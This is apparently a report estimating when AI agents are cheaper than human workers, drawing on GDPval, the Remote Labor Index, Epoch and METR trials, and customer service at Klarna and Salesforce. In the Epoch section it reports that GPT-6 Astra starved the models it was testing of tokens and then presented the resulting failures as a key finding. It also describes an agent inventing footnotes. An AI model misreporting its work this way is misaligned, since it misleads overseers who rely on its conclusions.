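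That judgement applies to models that newer ones have overtaken. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 scores twice as high as Opus 4.8 on the Frontier-Bench test, costs less per task and wastes less effort on dead ends. An agent that wastes less effort would get more from the same budget, and one that finds new kinds of improvement would keep progressing for longer.

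### If computing power becomes scarce

The case against Ord depends on inference staying cheap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that computing could become at least ten times as expensive in the coming years, according to a summary by Jack Clark. Demand from AI systems would raise the price of computers, and people would stop using them for low-value purposes such as generating short videos. Patel expects prices to fall again once robots do much of the work of making computers.

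A tenfold rise in token prices would turn a 3% cost ratio into 30%. In the starting case of the cost rule, the tokens for a $150 task would cost $45 instead of $4.50, and the firm's expected saving would fall from $45.50 to $5. Cost would then keep many firms from using agents that could do the work. But prices would rise that far only if other buyers would pay that much for the same computing power, and some of those buyers would probably be firms whose agents succeed more often or need less checking.

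## The cost of checking and correcting agents' work

Someone has to write the instructions for an agent's task, gather the files it needs, wait for the result, check it, and correct it or redo the job. Their time is paid at their wage, so cheaper tokens do not reduce this cost. A better model can reduce it if its work needs fewer corrections or its mistakes are easier to find.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already written. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions it was meant to cover. Ho gave about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The new drafts fixed some problems and introduced others, and he decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch. If each comment took two minutes at $75 an hour, the feedback cost $100, on top of the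 full cost of writing the article.

Ho also asked an agent to copy a finished article into Epoch's newsletter software, the easier part of a publishing job that takes him about two hours. The agent invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Someone who has to watch the agent throughout saves no time, however little the agent costs.

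### Expert review in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of checking and redoing AI models' work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks for 44 occupations. On 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

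A professional took 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages, and a grader took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost about 76 cents. On those figures alone, leaving out the grader's time, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper and 90 times faster than the professional.

Patwardhan and colleagues then supposed that an expert reviews the model's work and does the whole job again if it is not good enough. This is the cost rule from the start of the report, with the model's win rate against professionals as the acceptance rate. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, so the expected cost was

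$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

That saves $54, or 15%. The table shows how many times cheaper and faster each model was than an unaided professional. A figure below 1 means using the model cost more or took longer.

| Method | GPT-5, cost | GPT-5, speed | GPT-4o, cost | GPT-4o, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the output unchecked | 474 | 90 | 5,172 | 327 |
| Try once, review, redo if needed | 1.18 | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
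| Keep trying and reviewing until one is good enough | 1.63 | 1.39 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o cost about 7 cents a task, a tenth as much as GPT-5, but it won only 12.5% of comparisons and would have lost the firm money. At these review costs, a model has to win about 24% to break even. The bottom row is less certain than the middle one. Patwardhan and colleagues think it is too pessimistic about the models, because reviewers would improve their prompts and get faster with practice. But it also assumes that a model is as likely to succeed at a task after failing it once as it was on the first try.

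Free tokens would save the firm another 76 cents per task, while halving the review time would save $43. If each review still took 109 minutes, even a model that won every comparison would still cost about a quarter as much as a professional.

Newer models win more often. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026. If parity means winning half the comparisons, and the other costs stayed the same, a single try would be 1.35 times cheaper than a professional.

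Several of the study's assumptions may make the models look worse than they are in practice. The review times come from graders who were comparing two or more pieces of work, which probably takes longer than checking one. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reviewing the professional's work, though many firms would review it.

The quality standard was also high. When a second group of experts reviewed GPT-5's work that had lost to a professional's, they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, nearly half acceptable but weaker, and 23% better than the professional's. A firm that used everything except the bad and catastrophic work would accept about 82% of GPT-5's results. Its expected cost would fall to about $151 a task, less than half the professional's price, though some of the work would be worse.

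The calculation also favors the models because experts had already written full instructions for every task, and it leaves out their pay for writing them. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

The calculation also leaves out the damage from very bad mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work, or roughly 2% of all its work, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed these cases and each cost $3,000, the firm would lose its whole $54 saving. Reviewers do miss errors, and Fortune (2026) reports that Deloitte produced two reports riddled with fabrications for government clients in Australia and Canada.

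### How often a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, is a stricter test than GDPval. Agents attempt real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis, and human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the result. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

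At an acceptance rate of 15.8%, an agent saves money only if attempting and checking a job together cost less than 15.8% of the human price. In GDPval, checking alone cost 24% of the human price. If freelance projects are as expensive to check, a firm that sent all of them to Fable 5 first would lose money even if inference were free.

Inference also added a noticeable cost. The evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project and the other two models up to $50. If every attempt used its full budget, each accepted project would cost about $950 in inference with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8, not counting the cost of checking the work. Actual spending was lower because the evaluators chose budgets that most projects would not exhaust.

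A firm can do better by giving agents only the kinds of project they are good at, but it may not be able to identify those projects by their length. In GDPval, models won less often on longer tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, yet could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

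Having another model check the work would turn supervision into a token cost. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and tuned it until its acceptance rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. On newer models, it accepted far more projects than people did. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, compared with 8.3% for people, and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3%. If a firm relied on this judge, human evaluators would have rejected at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects it accepted and at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 ones.

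The judge failed partly because checking this work takes the same skills as doing it. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and supplied a crude 3D model that did not match it. A checker has to open the model in the right software to notice the mismatch. AI checking still helped before the work reached a person, as the results improved when a second agent criticised each draft and the first revised it.

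Acceptance rates are much higher for short pieces of text. AI CERTS's *MIT AI Study Signals Predictable Workplace Automation* describes a study with more than 17,000 human ratings of AI work on text tasks. About half the results were usable without edits in mid-2024, and about 65% were a year later. Fortune reports that success rates were lower for skilled legal and IT work and generally higher for written tasks in construction and maintenance jobs. These rates include work that was only just good enough, so a demanding employer would accept less.

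In software, an agent's measured success depends heavily on the standard for accepting its work. Towards AI's *TAI #209* reports that Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, where a program checks bug fixes. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, which tests whether code is fit to add to a real project. *Claude Fable 5, or Mythos for the masses* explains that open-source maintainers built FrontierCode to grade style, test quality and unnecessary changes as well as correctness. FrontierCode's tasks are also different and probably harder, so the stricter standard explains only part of the gap.

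Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch judged agents' work by its own standards for staff. Epoch gave each of six leading models 11 tasks from its daily work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt per task with no human help.

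*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a manager who read only the conclusions could easily have believed.

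Epoch had dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step. Epoch repeated the exercise in November 2026 with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Correcting a draft instead of starting again

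An agent whose work is never acceptable as it stands can still save money, because correcting a draft may be cheaper than starting again. If correction costs a fraction *c* of the human cost, the expected cost becomes

*a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*cH*

In the starting case of the cost rule, the attempt and the check cost $29.50 and a person would charge $150. Suppose the agent never succeeds outright, but correcting each draft takes half as much work as doing the job from scratch. The firm then pays $104.50, the same as it would if the agent succeeded half the time and its failed drafts were useless. The agent saves money as long as correction costs less than about 80% of the human price.

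Few studies measure *c* directly. A trial can avoid the need to measure it by timing people on whole tasks with and without AI, since that time includes every minute of instructing, waiting, checking and correcting. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

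The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. If a firm pays $150 for two hours of such work without AI, the same work with AI would cost $178.50 plus tokens, but the developers' own estimate would put the labor cost at $120.

The models in that trial are long out of date, and the developers knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. METR began a larger study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published results in February 2026. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

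METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, could not easily say how long each task had taken.

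Developers' own estimates are higher. METR cites self-reports of about a twofold gain in productivity but urges a great deal of caution, and developers in the 2025 trial were wrong about the direction of the effect. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model led its staff to add eight times as many lines of code, but this is weak evidence of how much useful work they did, and someone has to review and maintain the extra code.

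### Customer service at Klarna and Salesforce

A customer service conversation lasts minutes, so having an employee check each one would cost about as much as having the employee answer it. Companies instead let the agent reply directly and pass some cases to people. Customers do much of the checking and lose time when the agent makes mistakes.

The payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its assistant, built on OpenAI's models, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer service chats and, by Klarna's account, equal to the work of 700 full-time human agents. Customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, contacted Klarna again about the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

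At that rate, the assistant would handle 27.6 million conversations a year, so the expected gain was about $1.45 per conversation. Klarna did not publish what it paid per conversation or how many the assistant resolved, so the cost per resolved case cannot be calculated.

The figure of 700 agents is lower than the number of chats would suggest. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for about 2,600 people. Human agents may have handled several chats at once, and the assistant probably took the easier questions. Suppose two-thirds of chats take a person six minutes and the rest take 21, for an average of 11. An assistant that took all the short chats would handle two-thirds of the chats but only 36% of the work. The chats left for people would then be longer and more expensive on average than before.

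In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, resulting in "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept its AI assistant, and that November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna had mostly used outsourcing firms for customer service, so these figures are estimates of labour it did not have to buy, not counts of dismissed employees.

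Salesforce, which sells business software, launched its Agentforce agents in late 2024 at $2 per conversation. In May 2025 it added the option of paying 10 cents per action, such as looking up an order, so a conversation with five actions costs 50 cents. In February 2025 Salesforce reported that Agentforce had handled 380,000 conversations on the company's own help site, resolving 84% and passing 2% to people.

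At the $2 list price, that comes to $2.38 per resolved case. But the remaining 14% of conversations were neither resolved nor passed on. Some of those customers may have given up, and others may have called or written to a person later. Suppose a person charges $10 to resolve a case. If only the 2% that were passed on reach a person, each resolved case costs $2.56. If the other 14% also reach one, the cost is $3.60. Both figures are well below $10, but they exclude the cost of setting up the agent and keeping its information up to date.

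Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of them to other jobs. The following month it estimated that AI in customer service was saving it about $100 million a year. That is about $25,000 for each of the 4,000 posts cut, which is low for a year's pay in technical support. Salesforce has not published enough to explain the low figure. Some of the posts may have been in countries with lower wages, some of the people were still on the payroll in other roles, and the company may have subtracted the cost of running the agents.

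In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives had become less confident in language models over the previous year, and that the company was relying more on fixed rules for steps that must happen every time. These rules make an agent more predictable, but Salesforce's customers have to pay people to write them and update them whenever a product or policy changes.
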